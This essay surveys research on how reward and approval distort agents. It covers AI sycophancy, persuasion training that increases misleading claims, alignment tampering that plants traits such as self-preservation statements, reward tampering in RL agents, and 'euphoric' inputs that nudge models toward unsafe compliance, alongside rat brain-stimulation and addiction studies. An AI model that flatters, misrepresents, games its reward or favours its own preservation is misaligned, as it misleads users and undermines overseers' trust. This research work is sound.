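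The experiment involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. It shows what training does if some users reward harm, but does not measure how many do.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but the company did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

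Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI was therefore relying on users' approval to catch a fault that approval had probably helped to cause. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the fault to paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

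### How sycophantic models are in 2026

Sycophancy remains widespread, though its measured rate varies greatly with the model and the test. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models the same opening messages from users who were leaning towards one of two choices. Every model offered more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

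*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found larger differences among 17 models. Mistral's models were sycophantic in 40% of cases and Qwen's in 35%, compared with 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini. Among the 12 models with a score on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, those with higher scores were less sycophantic. Earlier work had found that sycophancy rose with model size. Developers may have trained their best models harder against sycophancy, so the newer correlation doesn't show that capability itself reduces it.

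An average rate of sycophancy can obscure large differences between cases. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how far a user's fairly confident opinion shifted ten models' judgements. The shift was about 40 percentage points larger where a model's own repeated answers split almost evenly than where they were consistent. This fits the calculation about Sydney, in which a model that rarely agreed had little agreement to amplify. Even on the cases it had answered consistently, Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 17.5 points.

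Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), 9% of these conversations showed sycophancy, but the rate was 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. New training data then helped to halve the rate in relationship conversations from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Efforts to reduce sycophancy can go too far. Anthropic found much less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage users too much.

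These figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's came from an automatic classifier, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* warns that researchers often use such classifiers without checking them against human perception. It also cites evidence that models respond quite differently to a user's questions than to a user's assertions.

### Moloch's Bargain

A company may want its model to win over an audience as well as satisfy a user. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training a model to do this affects its honesty. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people with different life stories, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

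One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items in each setting and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content.

In the table, gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points. The other columns give the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

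| Setting, model and method | Gain | False or misleading claims | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen, rejection | +0.08 | 0.91 → 1.43 | – |
| Sales, Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91 → 1.27 | – |
| Sales, Llama, rejection | +6.26 | 2.28 → 2.41 | – |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28 → 2.60 | – |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection | +2.41 | 5.70 → 6.97 | Populism 26.69 → 30.01 |
| Elections, Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70 → 7.23 | Populism 26.69 → 29.87 |
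| Elections, Llama, rejection | +4.16 | 5.08 → 6.41 | Populism 23.02 → 24.45 |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08 → 6.41 | Populism 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media, Qwen, rejection | +5.44 | 1.66 → 3.97 | Unsafe encouragement 1.60 → 1.69 |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66 → 4.79 | Unsafe encouragement 1.60 → 1.86 |
| Social media, Llama, rejection | +2.82 | 7.78 → 6.64 | Unsafe encouragement 0.98 → 1.24 |
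| Social media, Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78 → 5.53 | Unsafe encouragement 0.98 → 1.37 |

Harm increased in most comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the reported figure was 78.

The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look more consistent than its table does, because two of its three examples pair a gain from one model with harms from another. For sales, the abstract reports a 6.3% increase alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3 is a lead in win rate, not a change in sales, and the two numbers come from different versions of Llama. The version with that lead had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the detector.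 For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 with increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism, which come from a version of Qwen that gained 2.4. The social media figures, a gain of 7.5 with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more unsafe encouragement, all come from one model.

Large percentage increases can also come from small numbers. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about 15 flagged pitches instead of 9, and that trained version won almost no extra customers, so the result hardly shows that dishonesty helped it succeed. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and less false. El and Zou report a strong correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten comparisons, but each comparison has only three data points, one for the untrained model and one for each of its two trained versions.

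El and Zou checked GPT-4o's harm detection against their own labels on only 20 messages for each type of harm. The labels matched on 18 of the 20 for every type except unsafe encouragement, where they matched on 16. Only ten of the messages for each type were harmless, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, which would exceed the measured rate of misrepresentation. Counting populism as a harm is also a political judgement, since, as El and Zou acknowledge, populism can reflect genuine public feeling.

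A repeat of the experiment used an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models won again, and on average misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, which confirms the gain in appeal but does not measure the harm. Training for an audience's approval can therefore make messages less honest, but how often it does so depends on the model, the task and the audience.

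### Alignment tampering

In these experiments, the model adapts to its audience's preferences. A model can also distort the record of those preferences, because raters usually compare answers that the model itself wrote. Suppose the cleaning robot writes a clear report whenever it mentions a certain brand of dust bag and a muddled one whenever it does not. Its owner prefers clear reports and has no opinion about dust bags, but her ratings favour the reports that mention the brand. Training on those ratings can produce a robot that mentions the brand every time.

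Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately built such a case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

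When two answers were otherwise alike, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Yet training on its rankings raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. Using a trained reward model to pick the best of several answers also amplified more worrying traits, such as sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and statements in favour of the model's own preservation.

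The keyword spread because it was linked to answer quality. It did not spread when answers with and without it were equally good, but a slight advantage in quality was enough to raise its share from 11% to 33% when a reward model picked the best of 16 answers. Independent reward models that gave the keyword itself lower scores still spread it, because they rewarded the better answers in which it appeared. Collecting new comparisons and retraining eventually suppressed the keyword, but answer quality then improved more slowly.

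Reward hacking and reward tampering are both ways of getting more reward. In alignment tampering, the model earns reward for the quality of its answers and could earn just as much without the keyword, but the process reinforces the trait that accompanies that quality. This can happen without the model wanting to preserve the trait or knowing that it is in training, although the word "tampering" suggests a purpose. Someone could also exploit the same weakness deliberately to plant a trait. It is an open question whether alignment tampering arises in ordinary training, where researchers haven't built the link between trait and quality.

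### Likes, shares and outrage

People also learn from the reactions to what they say. William Brady, Killian McLoughlin and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and tested whether the likes and shares a user's outrage received one day predicted how much outrage the user expressed the next.

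In one study, users who received more approval for outrage expressed more of it afterwards. The effect was small. A doubling of likes and shares, such as 10 reactions to an angry post from someone who usually got 5, was associated with about 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect could add up over months of posting, or be larger for politicians whose angry posts attract many times their usual response, but the study did not measure how far either process goes.

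Anger and approval might rise together because the news gets worse, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 participants in all. Participants chose posts to share on a simulated Twitter, where the experimenters controlled which kind received more approval. Those who earned more likes for outraged posts came to choose such posts more often, which is evidence that the feedback caused the change. In the Twitter data, users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage overall but responded less to likes and shares, perhaps because outrage was already the norm around them.

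An angry post can be sincere and accurate, so more outrage does not by itself mean less honesty. The study measured what people expressed, not what they felt. Approval distorts communication if it makes people sound angrier than they are, or if readers assume the anger in their feeds fairly represents what others feel.

### What speakers and listeners lose

When a speaker says whatever earns approval, the listener can't correct the speaker's mistakes, so the speaker stops getting honest feedback. If the robot reports "All clean" every evening, whatever the state of the hall, its owner learns nothing from the report, just as the robot learns nothing through a covered lens. She has no reason to open the hall door, so she can't tell the robot what it missed, and she gives it the same good rating she would give for a clean hall.

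Listeners can allow for a speaker's bias if they know about it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. About 62% of the points the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, final choices were 0.22 standard deviations closer together for those who used the chatbot than for those who didn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push participants' choices further apart.

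The chatbot was slanted, but it still supplied facts and objections that people had not considered. A more flattering version, with 77% of its considerations on the user's side, removed most of this benefit. With that version, people's choices were about as far apart as without any advice, so sycophancy in this experiment did not make people more extreme.

Personal conflicts may be harder, because the other person is absent. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair it than people who used a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic model also mentioned the other person less often. This is compatible with the finding on decisions, because that experiment compared AI advice with no advice, while this one compared two kinds of AI advice. Participants trusted the sycophantic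 model more and were more likely to return to it, so a reward based on their ratings would have favored the model that served them worse.

### When pleasing the listener is the goal

Speakers are often right to please their listeners. Someone who asks for a birthday poem wants to enjoy it, and someone in mourning may want comfort more than analysis. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training on preferences works well when people can judge success at once, as with a clear explanation or a working program. In cases like these, approval is either the goal itself or good evidence that the goal has been met.

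People also do not seem to want endless flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. The differences were small, and the ordinary one already flattered them, so companies may have little to gain from either increasing sycophancy or removing it.

Approval is a poor guide to what an agent should say when listeners cannot check what they hear, or when the consequences come after the rating. A user who receives a false flight confirmation is satisfied until they learn at the airport that they have no booking. Approval is also a poor guide when an answer harms someone other than the listener, such as the other person in a quarrel. A person who asks whether a business plan will work usually wants an accurate answer, even if good news would earn a higher rating.

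Anderson, Kumar and colleagues propose that developers offer an optional mode that serves users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the AI acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them, and they could overrule any objection it raised. Because they would choose the role in advance, users could get comfort when they asked for it without being given it in place of advice.

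Such a mode would need to measure success later, for example by progress towards a goal or reduced regret. These measures are closer than a thumbs-up to what people want from advice, but they are still proxies. A coach rewarded when clients report few regrets can earn that reward by giving better advice or by persuading clients that they have nothing to regret.

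## Action: addictive stimuli and compulsive choice

A smoker may know that cigarettes damage her lungs, conclude that she should quit, honestly tell her children so, and still light another one. A stimulus can capture action in this way when it is so rewarding that an agent keeps repeating whatever delivers it. In the best-known demonstration, a rat pressed a lever to stimulate its own brain through an electrode.

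### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In 1953, James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was studying a region of the rat's midbrain that controls sleep when one of his electrodes missed its target. He gave that rat a mild electric shock to the brain whenever it entered a certain corner of its box, and the rat kept going back. In an account quoted by Thompson (1999) in *James Olds*, Olds said he first assumed that the shocks made the rat curious, but soon found that he could lead it almost anywhere by giving it another shock for each step in the right direction. Nobody definitively confirmed where the electrode had landed, but according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, X-ray images suggested that the tip was in or near the septal area, a region of the forebrain.

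In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954), rats could press a lever to send electric current into their own brains. By Olds's account, the first rat learned this in two to five minutes and then pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenters switched off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, but a single shock given without a lever press set it pressing again.

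Olds (1958) reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that how often rats pressed the lever depended heavily on where the electrode was. With no current, they pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the lever lay in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that.

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| No current, after the first hour | 5 or fewer |
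| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400–1,100 |
| Preoptic area of the forebrain | about 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

The effect of brain stimulation depended on the electrode's position. In an early survey of 76 electrodes, 36 made rats seek the current and 11 made them avoid it.

Olds also made rats travel for the current, because frantic pressing in a small box might be a kind of seizure. He compared rats running a maze for stimulation with rats running it for food. None of the rats had eaten for 24 hours. The stimulation group learned almost as quickly and ended up running just as fast. Their average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds to about 50, then 30, then 12, so they were evidently running towards something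 they expected. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet, and well-fed rats endured stronger shocks for brain stimulation than hungry rats did for food.

Hungry rats sometimes chose brain stimulation over food. One rat that had gone 24 hours without food learned a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. It received stimulation halfway down the right arm, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the mash.

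One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed a lever for stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. With septal stimulation, by contrast, a rat that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours. Rats also do not always prefer a stronger current. Stein and Ray (1959) gave them two levers that both delivered stimulation, but one slightly raised the current and the other lowered it. The rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range.

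The popular claim that rats will starve for this stimulation holds under particular conditions. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats only one hour a day to press a lever for food. A second lever delivered brain stimulation during the same hour, so time spent on stimulation was lost to eating. Some rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent the hour on stimulation and starved, while rats with septal electrodes ate enough to live. Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had reported in 1964 that rats with stimulation available around the clock still ate and slept.

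Electrical brain stimulation seems to act partly through the same systems as ordinary rewards. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that all the rats that ate when stimulated also stimulated themselves at high rates. Depriving them of food often made them stimulate themselves more. Olds later used finer electrodes and found some sites that produced only eating, only drinking or only self-stimulation, so the systems overlap but are not identical.

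### Two patients

A few people have also been able to stimulate their own brains. In 1972, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, described a man known as patient B-19, who had epilepsy and depression. Heath gave him a button that stimulated his septal area. In three-hour sessions, the man pressed it between 900 and 1,500 times, and he protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath was using the stimulation to try to change the man's homosexuality. This was indefensible as treatment, and it also makes the case poor evidence, because the patient had reason to tell his doctors what they hoped to hear.

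Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The current also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She begged her family to keep the device away from her, and then demanded it back.

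Her behavior comes closer than any rat's to what people mean by addiction, since she plainly had other goals and saw that she was failing to meet them. But these are two striking cases in people who were already ill, so they don't show how a typical person would behave. Relief from pain may also have been part of the attraction for the woman.

### A signal that learning cannot cancel

One explanation of addiction starts from how agents learn to forecast reward. Many reinforcement learning programs use the reward prediction error, the amount by which things turned out better or worse than expected. If an agent moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the error is

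$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

and the agent corrects its forecast by a fraction $\alpha$ of it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta.$$

Once the forecast is right, $\delta$ is zero and learning stops.

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that some neurons in monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, behave much like $\delta$. The neurons fired when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. After the monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, they briefly stopped firing when it was due.

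Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine by acting directly on the brain, however well the user has predicted the drug's effects. The neuroscientist David Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a computational process gone awry*, added this surge to the prediction error as a term $D$:

$$\delta = \max\big\{\gamma\,[r + V(s')] - V(s) + D,\; D\big\}.$$

(Redish also discounts $r$, which doesn't affect the argument.) Because of the maximum, the error never falls below $D$, however high the forecast $V(s)$ gets, so each dose raises the forecast again.

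Suppose one lever delivers food worth 1, and another delivers a drug with an ordinary reward of 0.5 and a surge $D$ of 0.5. No further reward follows either one, $\gamma$ is 1, and the rat corrects half of each error.

| Trial | Error, food | Value of food lever afterwards | Error, drug | Value of drug lever afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
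| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

The two levers have the same learned value for the first two trials. After that, the food lever's value settles at 1, its true value, while the drug lever's value rises by 0.25 with every dose. Without the maximum in the formula, the drug lever's value would also have settled at 1. A drug in this model therefore differs from a very large reward, because the rat stops learning from a meal worth 100 once it expects 100.

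The model predicts that a drug that always produces a positive error should not show blocking, a standard learning effect. If a rat already knows that a tone means food, and the experimenter adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light because the food is no surprise. The drug should always be a surprise, so a light added in the same way should gain value. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues (2007) tested this in rats with cocaine as the reward, but found ordinary blocking. The added stimulus acquired less power to reward behaviour when another stimulus already predicted the drug.

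Choice experiments are also evidence against the idea that a drug's learned value keeps growing. Magalie Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the saccharin. Neither larger cocaine doses nor a history of escalating cocaine use reversed the preference. Under Redish's model, cocaine should eventually have become more valuable to the rats than any natural reward. The model does show how a fault in the learning signal could make a drug overvalued, but these results would better fit a surge in that signal that learning partly cancels, or that affects only some of the brain's learning, than one that never fades.

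### Wanting without liking

In *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Norgren (2015) credits the 1954 experiment with locating pleasure in the brain. However, lever presses measure only how often a rat seeks the current, and an animal could seek something intensely without enjoying it much. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that the brain separately produces the motivational pull of a reward, which they call "wanting", and the pleasure of receiving it, which they call "liking".

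Researchers measured liking by watching rats' faces instead of having them press a lever. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, as human babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains would not feed themselves and would have starved with food beside them, yet they still licked their lips when an experimenter put sugar into their mouths. Mutant mice with extra dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

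Another experiment also separates wanting from learned value. Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid it. The experimenters then made the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salt unpleasant. A value based only on past prediction errors would still have been negative, so the lever's attraction must have depended partly on the state of the rat's body at that moment.

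In Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, especially to sights and places linked with the drug, while liking stays the same or declines. This would explain why people relapse after years without the drug, even when they expect little pleasure from it. It also suggests another reading of the two patients. Stimulation aroused sexual feelings in both but brought neither to orgasm, and B-19's hundreds of presses may reflect a strong urge to press again more than bliss.

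Parkinson's disease offers evidence from far more people, because many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or eating in 17% of those taking agonists, compared with 7% of those not taking them. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the patients. In many cases, though, the behaviour stops when the patient comes off the drug.

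### Pressing on despite punishment

Researchers usually test for compulsion by attaching a penalty to the reward, since frequent use alone does not amount to compulsion. Optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, lets them run this test without drugs or electrical current that spreads to other neurons. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice could press one lever to activate their dopamine neurons for five seconds and another that did nothing. They soon preferred the first, while control mice without light-sensitive neurons did not. When the experimenters swapped the levers, the three mice in that test changed their preference, so they were still pursuing the stimulation and not just pressing in the same place.

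Vincent Pascoli and colleagues (2018) let mice press a lever that directly stimulated their dopamine neurons, then added an electric shock. Only some of the mice kept pressing. In those mice, the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to weigh outcomes, to the dorsal striatum, which helps to select actions, had become lastingly stronger. Artificially strengthening these connections in mice that had given up made them press despite the shock, and weakening them in the persistent mice reduced their pressing. All the mice had received the same dopamine stimulation, so a powerful reward signal was not enough to produce compulsion without a further change in the circuit that selects actions.

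One such change may be a shift from pursuing an outcome to acting from habit. Experimenters can tell the two apart by making the outcome less attractive. For example, they let a rat fill up on the food pellets it has been working for, then return it to the lever. The rat will press less if it was pressing to get pellets, but about as much as before if it was pressing from habit. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* used this test with food and, as its title indicates, links persistence under punishment to habit.

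Dopamine is probably not the only route to such behaviour. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path* challenges the view that all rewarding brain stimulation acts through these neurons. Activating them with light is enough to make a mouse press a lever, but the current in Olds's rats may have worked partly by other means.

### Drug seeds in a game of Snake

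Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to reproduce addiction in a program that plays Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that gave more reward than an ordinary seed but made the snake grow much faster, which endangered its later score. Agents trained with the drug scored worse than agents for which the fruit was worthless, and they ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though this second difference was not significant.

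The drug here is an ordinary reward with a delayed cost, so the agent's predictions can come to match it, which they cannot do with the surge in Redish's formula. The stronger drug also fell well short of the paper's condition for guaranteed addiction. On the 8-by-8 board, the condition requires $(k-1)/\gamma$ to exceed 60, where $k$ is the drug's reward relative to a seed's, but with $k = 6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ it is only about 5.6. The experiment therefore shows that a tempting fruit can hold back learning, but it provides little evidence about addiction.

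### The button that satisfied every need

Limiting how much reward a signal can give seems like a natural protection against reward hijacking. The reward of eating is limited in this way, since a full stomach leaves no hunger to relieve. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether such a limited reward stays tied to its task when an agent can satisfy its needs by pressing a button.

The agent moves around a small grid where it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It has three needs: to see new views, to grasp things and to open things. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. Seeing a new view lowers the first slightly, picking up the key relieves the second, and changing the state of the door relieves the third. Metoyer defines the agent's total drive as the sum of the squares of the three needs,

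$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2,$$

which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The reward at each step is the fall in drive, $D_t - D_{t+1}$, and it is negative when the needs grow. Reaching the goal at step $t$ pays a separate task reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/640$.

The needs cannot pay more than 0.75 in one episode. Adding up the rewards over $T$ steps gives

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75,$$

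because every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the last one cannot be negative. Metoyer proves that the same ceiling holds when later rewards are discounted.

The button sets all three needs to zero, but the agent's total reward still stays within the ceiling. Pressing it at the start gives the full reward of 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, the drive after ten steps is 3 × (10/160)², or about 0.012, and a second press gives a reward of 0.012. The agent lost that same amount while its needs were growing, so the second press only cancels the loss.

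An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid, and in each one the best route he tried that used the button and then reached the goal earned at least 1.462 after discounting. On a simplified grid, the best possible policy pressed the button once when needs grew slowly and twice when they grew faster, and it reached the goal in both cases. Pressing was worth only 0.012 or 0.048 more than leaving the button alone. The dominance lemma, under which tampering beats honest work at every step, does not apply to a reward that runs out.

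Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, for two million steps per run. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task with a key, a locked door and a ball, they learned in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it.

Without the button, the need signal helped agents learn. In one standard setting, 11 of 20 agents learned the first task from the task reward alone. All 20 learned it when Metoyer added the needs, but only one did when he added both the needs and the button.

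At the slower rate of growth, these agents pressed the button on 6% or 10% of steps, less often than the one in seven expected from choosing among seven actions at random. At the faster rate they pressed it on 19% or 27%, so in neither case did they press it constantly like Olds's rats. Their choices were close to random overall. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes, and they wandered until time was nearly up. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93–96% of the reward available from their needs, but their total reward was less than half that of the best finishing routes.

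This is a failure of learning, because the reward favours finishing the task. A better learner would press the button once or twice and then finish. By contrast, agents with an incentive to tamper, like the maze agents that headed for the blue tile, tamper more reliably as they get better at pursuing reward. All but one of the 80 agents with the button reached the goal at some point, typically within the first 30,000 steps, so ignorance of the goal does not explain the failure. Most never learned to reach the goal again, whereas the language models in Boat Race never tried a full lap at all.

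Metoyer suggests an explanation for why the successes did not last, but says he has not tested it. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, so its needs stay low and it already earns most of the 0.75. The frequent small rewards for relief may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. PPO, as he used it, rescales each batch of experience by how much its results vary, which could make this worse. Turning the rescaling off did not settle whether it does, because agents without needs or a button then failed to learn the task too.

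Charging for the button solved the problem:

| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task, of 20 | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |
| No button | 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 agents would succeed with a penalty of 0.1 per press. The change may have been so sharp because the penalty discourages aimless pressing. Ninety-one presses would subtract 9.1, enough to cancel any reward the agent could get from meeting its needs. The penalty was also taken from the task reward, which the button could not reset.

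Some agents without a button behaved more like addicts. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. This habit was rare when needs grew slowly, but it came to dominate 18 of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/30 per step. At 1/20 per step, the agents that did this averaged −0.94 in discounted reward because their other two needs stayed near the maximum. No such habit lasted in the second task, and it disappeared from the first when Metoyer turned off the rescaling.

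The results come from one learning method and two small tasks. Metoyer did not vary how strongly PPO encourages random exploration, which matters for agents whose choices stayed nearly random. After the experiments, he computed the returns of the finishing routes for an agent that can see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them. The ceiling of 0.75 does not depend on these limitations, and it did not keep these agents on task.

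### Euphoric inputs for language models

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues searched for inputs that language models prefer to almost anything else. They had models choose between two experiences at a time, such as helping with good news or helping with a fraud, and used the choices to score each experience. They then optimised new inputs to score as high as possible and called these euphorics.

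Researchers produced some euphorics as text, using reinforcement learning. One describes sunlight through leaves, freshly baked bread and a loved one's hand. Other euphorics are images. To make these, the researchers started from random noise, then calculated how each pixel affected the model's preference and adjusted all the pixels slightly to increase it. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a summary of the work, they took 500 of these steps, and one model's score for an image rose from about −2 to 4.5, passing the best natural image around step 75. The finished images look like static to people, but the models described kittens, pandas, smiling families and gardens. The models also ranked the images above at least 97% of 644 written descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer.

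In the test closest to Olds's lever, a model chose among four options whose contents it did not know at first. Each led to a different kind of image: euphoric, pleasant natural, unpleasant natural, or optimised to be disliked. The model tried each option once, then chose freely for the rest of the 100 rounds. Three models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

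The Center for AI Safety calls this "addiction-like behavior", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. Any agent with a preference would choose the best of four options most of the time. The models gave up nothing by choosing the images, since they had no task to neglect and faced no punishment. A comparison with Pascoli's mice would need a test in which choosing the euphoric option made the model fail at something it otherwise pursued.

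Another experiment came a little closer. Researchers offered models euphoric images as a reward while the models handled unsafe requests, and the models complied more often. The increase was below five percentage points in most cases and usually no more than ten. The images did not noticeably reduce performance on standard tests of ability. An image made for one model had little or no effect on another.

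*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports a more basic objection from Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, who says the models may be playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel in the situation. Ren accepts that training may have taught models to sound grateful or distressed, but the researchers reply that their different measures agree. They optimised the images only for choices between pairs, yet the models' ratings of their own state also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful.

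That agreement makes it less likely that the images exploit a quirk of the choice test. It does not rule out that the model is playing a character, because a character would also choose, rate and write consistently. The descriptions of kittens and babies suggest how this could work. If the model represents the static as an intensely charming scene, then a model playing a warm-hearted assistant should respond with delight. On this reading, the images resemble the oystercatcher's giant egg because they exaggerate features that already attracted a favourable response.

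*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that states of this kind affect a model's behavior whether or not it is conscious, so whether anything feels good to the model matters less for predicting what it will do. According to the paper, repeatedly rejecting a model's work lowers the model's sense of how it is doing, and this predicts actions relevant to safety. An attacker who can make a model prefer an input could also use that input to influence its choices, although the small effects on unsafe requests suggest limited control over current models.

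### What helps people

Portenoy's patient asked her family to take the stimulator away, and later demanded it back. Many people with addictions change their minds in the same way as temptation approaches. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained this by the shape of the curve with which people discount the future. Suppose the present worth of a reward $A$ that is $d$ days away is

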